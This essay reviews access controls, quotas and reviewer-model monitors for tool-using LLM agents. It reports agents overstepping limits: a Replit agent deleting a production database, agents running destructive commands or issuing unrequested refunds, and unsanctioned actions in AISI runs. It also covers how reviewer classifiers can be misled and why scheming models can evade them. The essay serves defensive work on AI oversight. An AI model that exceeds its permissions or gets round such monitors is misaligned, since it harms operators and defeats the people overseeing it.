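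*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives agents tools by role instead. The agent starts with a short catalogue of roles, such as first-line support, which the operator chooses at the start of the session. When the agent selects a role, it receives that role's tools, and a server rejects calls to any other tool. The researchers tested the design in a simulation with six models. They work for Skilder, the company that sells it.

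In one test, a user received ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete accounts, claiming a manager's verbal approval. When the agent could see every tool, a destructive command ran in 23 of 60 trials. When a coordinating agent passed work to specialist agents, one of which had administrator tools, it ran in three trials. It never ran when the session's catalogue left out the administrator role. Removing the administrator specialist also gave a perfect score, so the benefit came from removing access, not from anything specific to Skilder's design.

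Another test involved a request for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to a manager. With every tool visible and no limit on amounts, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Under a limit of $500 per call, no larger refund went through, but the agent attempted one in only one trial, so the limit rarely blocked anything. In nine trials, the agent wrongly issued a $500 partial refund that the customer had not requested, which its permissions allowed.

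A further test separated the effect of roles from the effect of enforcing the order of steps. Company policy required the agent to offer two alternatives before a refund. Agents that could see every tool issued a refund too early in 9 of 30 trials, and agents with roles did so in 5. When an external check enforced the order, neither group issued a refund too early. Agents with the check but no roles completed the most trials, 27 of 30, compared with 24 for those with both.

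The role system made ordinary work less reliable for some models. Across four routine tasks, agents succeeded in 229 of 240 trials with every tool visible and in 198 with roles. Two of the cheaper models accounted for most of the difference, because they often failed to complete the steps for selecting a role. Three other models completed every routine trial with roles. But the role system saves tokens when a company has many tools. With 225 tools, one customer lookup used 9,084 tokens with roles and 51,330 without.

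### When boundaries are missing or wrong

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues, citing Replit, trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. They also present the case as an example of permissions that widened over time and of a product that allows everything by default. Each explanation suggests a different remedy: separate credentials for development, permissions that expire, or a stricter default. Under all three, the agent could change live data that its task did not require, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

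Wang and colleagues add that every public incident they collected involved a product or mode that was open by default. This is only weak evidence for closed defaults, since they do not compare how many people used each kind of product or what they used it for.

Test environments need boundaries too. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all attributed incidents during tests of their models to misconfigured evaluations. Misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to act outside a test, but not why it chose to. It also shows a weakness of fixed boundaries: people who believe a boundary is in place may stop watching for what it was supposed to prevent.

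The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in which agents had internet access and safety classifiers were off. That is about 8% of runs, a rate that would produce many such actions in a service that runs thousands of tasks a day. The count does not show how many of these actions a network limit alone would have prevented, because the classifiers were also off.

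### Narrow rules and the work they block

Critics of fixed boundaries object that rules narrow enough to be safe also block legitimate work, and that frustrated users respond by setting rules far broader than they need. The Python example shows how easily this happens. Wang and colleagues find that in most products, permissions only grow during a session, because users click "always allow" and nothing later withdraws the permission. They say that only two of the 21 products support narrowing permissions. That count seems too strict, since Anthropic lets Claude Code users remove a rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. But Wang and colleagues also observe that people rarely use such options.

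Precise rules are also hard to write. Whether an agent can safely delete all temporary files in a folder depends on what the project uses them for, and a list of commands doesn't include that information. Wang and colleagues find that ordinary users mostly write rules in plain language, which the model may not follow, while rules that software can enforce reliably usually require a developer or administrator. Having a model write the rules helps only partly. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered about 71% of the necessary constraints.

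The best reply is to grant access for a particular task and withdraw it afterwards. In Iyer and Babu's design, a risky tool appears when the task requires it and disappears once it is no longer the next step, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. Stettler and colleagues let an agent add a role partway through a conversation, as long as the role is in the session's catalogue. When a billing query turned into a suspected fraud, agents with roles succeeded in 53 of 60 trials, compared with 55 for agents that could see every tool from the start. Starting with limited access therefore lowered the success rate only slightly, at least when the user made the change of task clear. However, these roles do not expire during a session, so an agent that adds several keeps all their tools.

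A sandbox instead gives an agent broad permissions within a small space. For example, the agent can run any Python program, but the program can change only the project folder and cannot use the network. Any damage is then limited to the project, which the developer can restore from an earlier version. Users also have less reason to widen the rules because they see fewer permission prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced these prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

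Doshi and colleagues would go further and build agents for single jobs, because a calendar agent's needs are easier to specify than a general assistant's. In doing so, they partly concede the objection, since a general assistant will keep meeting tasks that its rules do not cover. For those tasks, somebody must either widen the rules or let a person or a reviewer model decide.

An agent can do harm even within a well-chosen boundary. The $500 partial refunds broke no rule, and a limit on each call does not restrict how many calls the agent makes. An agent that issued a hundred such refunds would pay out $50,000 without exceeding its permissions.

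## The case for fixed quotas: step limits, timeouts and spending caps

To prevent the hundred refunds, the payment system would need to limit their total value. If it allowed an agent $2,000 of refunds a day, it would reject the fifth $500 refund, however reasonable that refund looked. Quotas limit the agent loop in the same way. Besides step limits and spending caps, they include timeouts, which restrict how long a run or a single tool call may last.

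Fixed quotas work without anyone judging what the agent is doing. An approval prompt helps only if the user spots the problem, and a permission rule helps only if its author foresaw it. A quota stops the run at a set limit even if the user is asleep, the rules are too broad and the model keeps generating new attempts. Owners can therefore calculate their worst loss in advance. Whatever goes wrong, a thousand runs capped at $5 each can cost little more than $5,000.

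Something other than the model has to track steps, time and spending. Microsoft's article on TokenOps, its software for controlling the cost of agents, says the component that stops a run uses no language model, because an agent should not decide whether to stop itself. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin et al., 2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, likewise argues that a time limit written into a prompt is only a request to the model.

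The disadvantage of a quota is that it limits useful and useless work alike. It also limits only the quantity it measures, so a cap on the cost of running an agent does not limit the money the agent spends through its tools.

### Step limits from ReAct to current frameworks

Step limits are as old as the current agent loop. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, the method that popularised alternating between reasoning and tool use. They limited it to seven steps per question on one benchmark and five on another because more steps did not improve the results. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model with little supervision, let its user authorise a chosen number of actions at once. Early versions of LangChain, a framework for building agents, had a setting called max_iterations. LangChain's *Max Iterations* demonstrates the setting with a ReAct-style agent that repeats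 the same failing tool call until a two-step limit ends the run.

Current default step limits vary widely. Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party reference, gives 10 turns for version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's developer kit, the Agents SDK. The default is 25 in LangChain's core library, according to LangChain's *recursion_limit*, and 50 in Koog, according to its *maxAgentIterations*. Anthropic's kit has no default limit. CrewAI's *What advanced customization options are available for tailoring and enhancing agent behavior* describes a maximum number of iterations for each task and a separate limit on requests per minute. In December 2025, the automation company UiPath added a limit setting that accepts any value from 1 to 100. Its release notes, *Diciembre de 2025* (2025), give the setting's purposes as controlling cost, managing execution time and preventing infinite loops.

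These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic counts only passes that include a tool call. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents as graphs of connected operations, counts "supersteps". One superstep can run several operations at once, so 25 supersteps may involve far more work than 25 turns.

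Reaching a step limit does not show whether anything went wrong. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that the usual cause is an infinite loop, such as two operations that lead to each other, but that complex graphs can also reach the default limit normally. For those graphs it suggests raising the limit, for example to 1,000. A developer who does this without first checking for a loop could let an infinite loop run 40 times as long.

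### Why cost rises faster than the number of steps

A step limit is a poor guide to cost, because each step usually costs more than the one before. The harness resends the whole history with every request. If each step adds k tokens, the first request contains k tokens, the second 2k and the nth nk. Over n steps, the total input is

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2.

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the input. The table uses k = 2,000 and an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens.

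| Steps | Where this number appears | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Default in OpenAI's kit | 110,000 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 25 | Default in LangChain's core library | 650,000 | $1.95 | $0.33 |
| 50 | Default in Koog | 2.55 million | $7.65 | $1.04 |
| 100 | Maximum in UiPath | 10.1 million | $30.30 | $3.57 |

With caching, the provider stores its processing of the unchanged part of a request and charges less when the harness sends that part again. The last column assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them costs nothing extra. Only the k new tokens in each step are charged at full price, so the run costs as much as kn + 0.1k · n(n − 1)/2 full-price tokens. Caching reduces the cost of the 100-step run by 88%, but going from 50 steps to 100 still multiplies the cost by about 3.4.

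This growth has a limit. In this example, the request at step 100 contains 200,000 tokens, which would fill the input of many models. A harness that replaces older messages with a summary makes the following requests smaller.

Output tokens add to the bill, and so do subagents, which the main agent starts to work on parts of the task. Microsoft estimates the number of model calls in a run by multiplying the number of sequential steps by the number of parallel subagents. At the prices above and without caching, four subagents taking 50 steps each cost $30.60 in total, almost the same as one agent taking 100 steps, although they take twice as many steps. Steps also differ in how many tokens they use. Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as an ordinary model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy. Counting money or tokens is therefore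 a more direct way to limit cost than counting steps.

### How an enforced spending cap works

*Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, July 2026), demonstrates a spending cap on an agent that researches a software market. The agent could search the web and read pages, and its instructions were to continue until it was confident that its report was complete. Avilla set a deliberately low cap of $0.10. The session paused after 11 tool calls, at a cost of $0.12, before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed without a new message and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

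The two extra cents arose because Anthropic's platform checks the total between model requests, so a request that crosses the cap finishes before the session pauses. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes similar behaviour in a gateway, software that passes an agent's requests on to model providers. LiteLLM adds up the cost after each call and checks the total before the next one. In its example, a session with a $5 cap reaches $5.0032 before the gateway refuses further calls.

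An overshoot of one request is small at the start of a run but grows as the history gets longer. In the 100-step example, the input to the last request alone costs $0.60 without caching, so a cap needs a larger margin for long runs. To avoid the overshoot, the harness can reserve money before each request. It sends the request only if the remaining budget covers the input tokens plus the maximum output the request allows, and afterwards it releases whatever the request did not use. Microsoft's software has a similar check, which can also shorten the permitted output to make a request fit. However, the harness may refuse a request that would have stayed within the budget.

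Anthropic's cap covers both the main agent and its subagents. It counts spending at public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending the full amount. Developers can attach a cap only when they create a session, and if they remove it later, they cannot add another to that session.

### Caps per call, run, session, key and month

A cap also needs a scope, which determines what it adds up.

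| Scope | What the cap limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Call | One long response or slow tool | Any number of calls within the limit |
| Run | One task, from first step to last | Many runs at the same time |
| Session | One conversation, which may include several runs | New sessions, each with a fresh cap |
| Key | All requests that use the same credential | One run using up the budget that others need |
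| Month | The total bill | A runaway loop within the remaining budget |

Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on a key or team cannot stop a runaway run, because the total it acts on becomes known only after the run has finished. This is true of caps based on the monthly bill, but less true of gateways that add up spending as it happens, which Microsoft itself lists as able to stop requests. Such a gateway can interrupt a runaway loop, but perhaps only after the loop has used the rest of the month's budget, and it then refuses requests from every other agent on the same key. If a task normally costs $2 and the team has $1,000 left, the task can cost 500 times the normal amount before the cap stops it.

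Microsoft therefore recommends giving every run an identifier and counting all its calls against one budget. Its own test software initially kept a separate count for each process. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them, and the two shared a run with a $2 cap. Together they could spend $4 while passing every local check. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents read and update one shared record. LiteLLM also offers a budget per session, which adds up all calls with the same session identifier, but its counters expire after an hour by default, so the budget may not cover a longer run.

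In Microsoft's test of 27 trials, its controls reduced the average cost per run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. The test compared these controls with no controls, so it does not separate the effect of the cap from that of the other measures, such as switching to a cheaper model. Microsoft also does not report whether the answers were correct, and acknowledges that a cost cap does not detect wrong answers.

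### Timeouts for tools that do not finish

An agent takes no steps and uses no tokens while it waits for a tool, so a timeout will end the wait but a step limit or a spending cap in tokens won't. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally took less than an hour but once ran for six because one tool had no limit on its investigation time.

They model tools of this kind, most of whose calls finish quickly while a few run almost indefinitely. In their model, the probability that a call lasts longer than x minutes is (m/x)^α, where m is the shortest possible duration and a smaller α means that very long calls are more common. If α is 1 or less, the average duration is infinite. Given a value v for a completed call and a cost c for each minute of running time, the best timeout is

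β* = αv/c.

A call still running after x minutes has a chance of roughly α/x of finishing in the next minute, so waiting another minute is worth about αv/x. Once that falls below c, it is better to stop. If a completed call is worth 60 minutes of running time and α is 0.5, the best timeout is 30 minutes.

The formula depends on estimates of v and α, and Noumi and colleagues plot the model's predictions, not measurements. They find that a timeout that is too long generally does less harm than one that is too short, so it is safer to err on the long side when α is uncertain. They also recommend a total time limit for the session and a separate limit on the agent's turns, since many calls can each finish within the timeout and still add up to a very long run.

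### Separate budgets for each subtask

When an agent has one budget for the whole run, trouble early on can use up what later work needs. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, divide the budget among subtasks instead. Before the run, trusted software outside the model loads a fixed plan of subtasks and their dependencies. Each subtask receives its token budget once, when it becomes available, and the agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or renaming it. The next subtask becomes available only after the software has checked the business's own records, such as the status of an order, to confirm that the earlier one is complete, rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished.

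The researchers based the size of these budgets on ordinary runs. For each model and type of task, they estimated a high but normal level of demand, starting from the 95th percentile. They then took the greater of this estimate and the maximum size of the subtask's first request, and added 2%.

They tested the design on 127 customer-service tasks, mostly in telecoms, retail, airlines and banking, and compared it with an agent that had the same plan but no subtask budgets. The budgets did little harm on ordinary tasks. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with budgets completed 86% and the agent without them completed 83%.

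The researchers then simulated three attacks intended to waste tokens. With Qwen, at the highest intensity of each attack, the design reduced token use by 77% when tools returned oversized results, by 23% when irrelevant content accumulated in the history, and by 5% when tools repeatedly returned errors. In the second attack, the tight budget also lowered the success rate, from 57% without the design to 43% with it.

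The design suits tasks that an operator can divide in advance and check against reliable records, such as changing a flight. It doesn't suit a task like "Improve this codebase", because the agent discovers the subtasks as it works and there is no reliable record of when the code is good enough.

### Stopping when the work stops changing

A fixed count can stop an agent that is about to succeed, or let one continue long after it has stopped improving its work. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tests a rule that looks at the work itself. In the experiment, one model role writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. After each round, software converts the draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures how far it has moved:

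dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

where eₜ is the embedding of draft t. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft.

Shrivastava generated all six drafts once for each of 60 test questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules could not come from chance variation in the writing. A model scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1.

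| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change in meaning | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| The same rule plus a quality check every round | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |

Stopping the loop when the drafts stopped changing saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a small loss. Checking quality in every round used far more tokens than it saved by skipping rounds. A lower fixed limit did better than either method. The experiment therefore supports the simple quota more than the rule designed to replace it, at least for short questions that a single draft can often answer. Choosing the best draft afterwards would have raised the score by 0.115, but none of the tested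 rules could identify that draft while the loop was running.

Shrivastava's loop also does not use tools, and repetition is harder to interpret in an agent that does. An agent that checks every minute whether a long test has finished may repeat itself for good reason, while one that keeps rewriting the same broken function may produce different text every time. Chen and colleagues therefore look for confirmed changes in the business's records as well as repeated calls. Rules based on progress still need a fixed limit as a backup. Shrivastava can prove that the loop always ends only because it has a maximum number of rounds that nothing can switch off.

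### What should happen at the limit

The simplest response to an exhausted quota is to stop with an error, but this can lose the work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that after the agent reached its turn limit, neither its final output nor the last tool result could be retrieved, although some of the work seemed complete. Another pass produced the same error. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how to return a prepared message instead, such as one that asks the user to narrow the request. This is clearer for the user but does not recover the work. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes how a program can track the remaining steps and return what it has before reaching the limit.

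Another possibility is to let the model write a final answer, which early LangChain offered as an alternative to a fixed message. In LangChain's demonstration, both of the agent's tool calls failed, yet the final answer was a confident statement that the failing tool was the right one for the question. An unfinished run can therefore look finished. If a security scan stops early, a reader who does not know this may take the lack of findings as a sign that the system is secure. Noumi and colleagues recommend keeping 5–10% of the session's budget for a report on what the agent did not cover.

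At about 80% of the budget, Microsoft's software switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer from what it already has. An advisory budget has a similar purpose.

Pausing preserves the most work. In Avilla's example, the files and the conversation remained intact, and the user only had to raise the cap. But someone has to decide whether to raise it. Anthropic's platform can notify another program when a session reaches its cap, and that program can extend the budget or leave the session paused. If the program always extends the budget, the cap no longer limits the session.

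The most serious objection to quotas is that they can stop an agent partway through a set of actions that need to be completed together. An agent changing a customer's flight might reach its limit after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one. A harness that stops between steps does not detect that the customer now has no flight. Microsoft accepts that halting a legitimate run can cause the outage the control was meant to prevent, so it halts runs only as a last resort.

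Undoing the completed part is possible for code under version control, but an airline may not restore a cancelled fare. Continuing is also risky if nobody knows which actions succeeded, because a retry could make a second booking. Chen and colleagues' software therefore checks the records first. It keeps successful actions and retries only those it can confirm did not happen. It sets aside 10% of the run's token budget for this recovery and makes at most three attempts.

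With the reserve for recovery, Qwen completed 55–64% of tasks across all intensities of the three attacks, compared with only 21–31% without it. A hard stop therefore caused many more tasks to fail than the subtask budgets themselves did on ordinary work. Recovery again depends on reliable records of what happened. Where there are none, developers can combine linked actions in a single tool, so that the harness can stop the agent before or after it changes a booking but not halfway through.

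## The case for a reviewer model that approves or blocks each action

Permission rules and quotas cannot detect whether an action makes sense. Supporters of reviewer models want a way to check each risky action against the user's request without a person present.

The main argument for a reviewer model is that the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer model blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule against granting that role would also have stopped someone with a task that required it.

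A reviewer model is also more consistent over long sessions. In Anthropic's tests, people blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the reviewer model's share stayed flat. The model can also review actions overnight, when no one is available to approve them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review. With approval prompts, the agent might have spent the night waiting for him to answer the first one.

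Many users had also stopped checking anything. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. For those users, even an imperfect reviewer model adds a check they didn't have.

### One tool call through auto mode

The best documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which the reviewer model is called the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misunderstand what the action will affect, follow an instruction planted in something it has read, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch the first two, because it had real examples of both.

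In one of those examples, the user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history, and it can be on the user's computer, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's permission rules to a command before the classifier reviews it, but ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one that allows every command starting with "python". Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows the project's tests, still apply. Users can suspend those too, but this adds a delay before nearly every shell command.

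If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, Claude Code approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder, which users can inspect afterwards through version control. Deleting a branch on a server is neither a read-only action nor an edit to those files, so the command goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The model first outputs a single token that allows or blocks the action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, it also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

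Anthropic says the classifier would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible and the user might have meant only local branches. The agent then receives a reason, usually just the name of the matching rule, and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task instead of working around the block. It could, for example, show the user the branches and ask which ones to delete. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

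A separate probe screens tool results before the agent receives them. If a web page or file seems to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to influence an agent that has probably been warned, and the resulting action has to pass a classifier that never received the text.

Subagents need an additional check because the task the main agent gives them appears where a user's message would be, so anything in it would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally its completed work. If the classifier finds a problem in the completed work, it adds a warning to the subagent's report but does not withhold the report.

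### Hard denials and the return to manual approval

A user can clear most blocks by sending a message that, according to Anthropic, names both the action and what makes it dangerous. The message normally covers one action. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history on the server, because it doesn't name the branch. Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But Claude Code does not store this as a rule, so the restriction can be lost when it summarises a long conversation.

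Hard denials are blocks that no message from the user can clear. By default, they cover data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users can add other categories.

Even a hard denial works only if the classifier correctly categorises the action. A user can also remove the built-in rule by accident, because a custom list replaces the default list unless it includes a marker that keeps the defaults. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules, which the harness applies before it runs the classifier.

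If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either number.

This fallback needs someone to answer the prompt. In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the threshold. It now blocks the action but lets the agent continue. This saves the rest of the work, but the agent could keep proposing blocked actions until a step limit or spending cap stops it.

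### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's explanations

When Claude Code sends an action for review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups such as file searches. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could contain a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It removes tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. The classifier often doesn't need either to judge an action. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can reject the transfer without reading the file.

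Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on real cases where the agent took too much initiative when it received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The arrangement Anthropic chose gives heavy weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when the user's message contained the instruction to make it.

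The classifier can lack facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that identifier or invented it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". The Makefile, a file of build instructions in the project, determines what this command deletes. In one project, it removes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire version history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

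Auto mode partly avoids this problem. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the script's text appears in its tool calls, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script does. But the text of a Makefile that existed before the session does not appear there. Claude Code now gives the classifier one fact that is missing from the tool calls. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a version-controlled project, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

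Wu and colleagues propose running each command before the reviewer decides whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, saves the state of an isolated container, runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent. It then gives a reviewer model a short report of what happened, including files changed, protected files read and network connections attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason. In their tests, Caper allowed fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems, including auto mode running with a classifier model from OpenAI. However, Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it switches off outside network access. It therefore suits builds and scripts better than commands that delete branches on a server.

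### What each check costs

Each check sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a classifier model, and the action waits for the reply. For example, 100 checks of 20,000 tokens each would add 2 million input tokens, or $6 at $3 per million before any caching discount. Most reads and edits skip the classifier, so the extra cost and delay come mainly from shell commands and network operations. To reduce the overhead of each check, the classifier's first stage generates only one token, and its second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing.

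In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these checks. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers, but according to its current documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards their token usage. In newer versions, Anthropic's server can review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests, in which case there are no separate calls to count.

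### From research preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier could still allow risky actions and recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

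Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised in the October announcement to email their administrators before changing the default. According to the current documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise, from Claude Code 2.1.283 onward. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, and administrators elsewhere can choose another default or switch auto mode off.

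From version 2.1.302, however, unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it. Unattended runs therefore get auto mode's advantage for overnight work only if someone selects that mode.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no additional permissions. Codex still works inside its sandbox. When it needs to act outside it, for example to edit a file elsewhere or contact a blocked website, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow the action, instead of the user.

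*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives the example of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

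| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other calls that need approval |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Tool results | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Reviewer's own investigation | None described; the harness supplies some facts | Read-only checks, used rarely |
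| Response to repeated denials | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | End of the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| User's power to override | A specific request clears most blocks, but not hard denials | Approval of one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer can still deny |

The main difference is in the evidence the reviewer sees. A Codex reviewer that receives tool results could check where job abc123 came from and read a Makefile before allowing a build. But those results may contain text written to mislead it, and the agent's messages may contain a poor argument for going ahead. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, but do not say whether withholding tool results would have prevented this.

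Neither product reviews every action. Without review, Codex can damage files inside its sandbox, and Claude Code can damage files through ordinary edits. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test of auto mode in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. OpenAI relies more heavily on the sandbox and requires one when its own staff use Codex. If Auto-review receives too many routine requests, the company advises users to adjust the sandbox's boundary before loosening the reviewer's policy.

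### Shared blind spots

A reviewer model can catch an agent's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and both companies use their own models to review their own agents. Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that, at launch, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the user had chosen, so a user who chose Sonnet 4.6 had the same model in both roles. The default classifier is now Sonnet 5. If that is unavailable, Claude Code generally uses the session's own model to review actions.

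Research on other tasks gives some reason for concern that a reviewer model will share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Using a different model from the same company may help only slightly. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models interpret their teammates, four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of one model.

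These studies did not test permission decisions, so they do not show how large the effect is for agents. To see why it matters, suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in one task out of 100, and its reviewer misses 10% of the harmful actions in a varied test set. If the reviewer's errors were independent of the agent's, harm would get through in one task out of 1,000. If the reviewer instead misses 40% of the harmful actions that this particular agent proposes, harm gets through in four tasks out of 1,000. Developers therefore need to test a reviewer on the agent's real mistakes, but these are hard to collect, and Anthropic's set had only 52 actions.

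In most of the misses Anthropic examined from these tests, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push. An overeager agent makes much the same error when it interprets a request too broadly. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct its error, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

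The best argument for a reviewer model is that it has a different job from the main agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training rewards the main agent for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This should help with errors that come from pursuing the task too hard, but not with a misunderstanding that both models share. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

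### Rules that the vendor sets

A company that uses auto mode also relies on Anthropic's judgement about what counts as dangerous, and Anthropic can change the default rules. In March, they blocked the agent from pushing changes to a project's main branch. They now generally allow pushes to any branch of the current project, including the main one. Other changes made the rules stricter, such as a later block on requesting a cloud machine's own credentials. Even if a team never edited its settings, its agent could do something that the classifier would have blocked months earlier.

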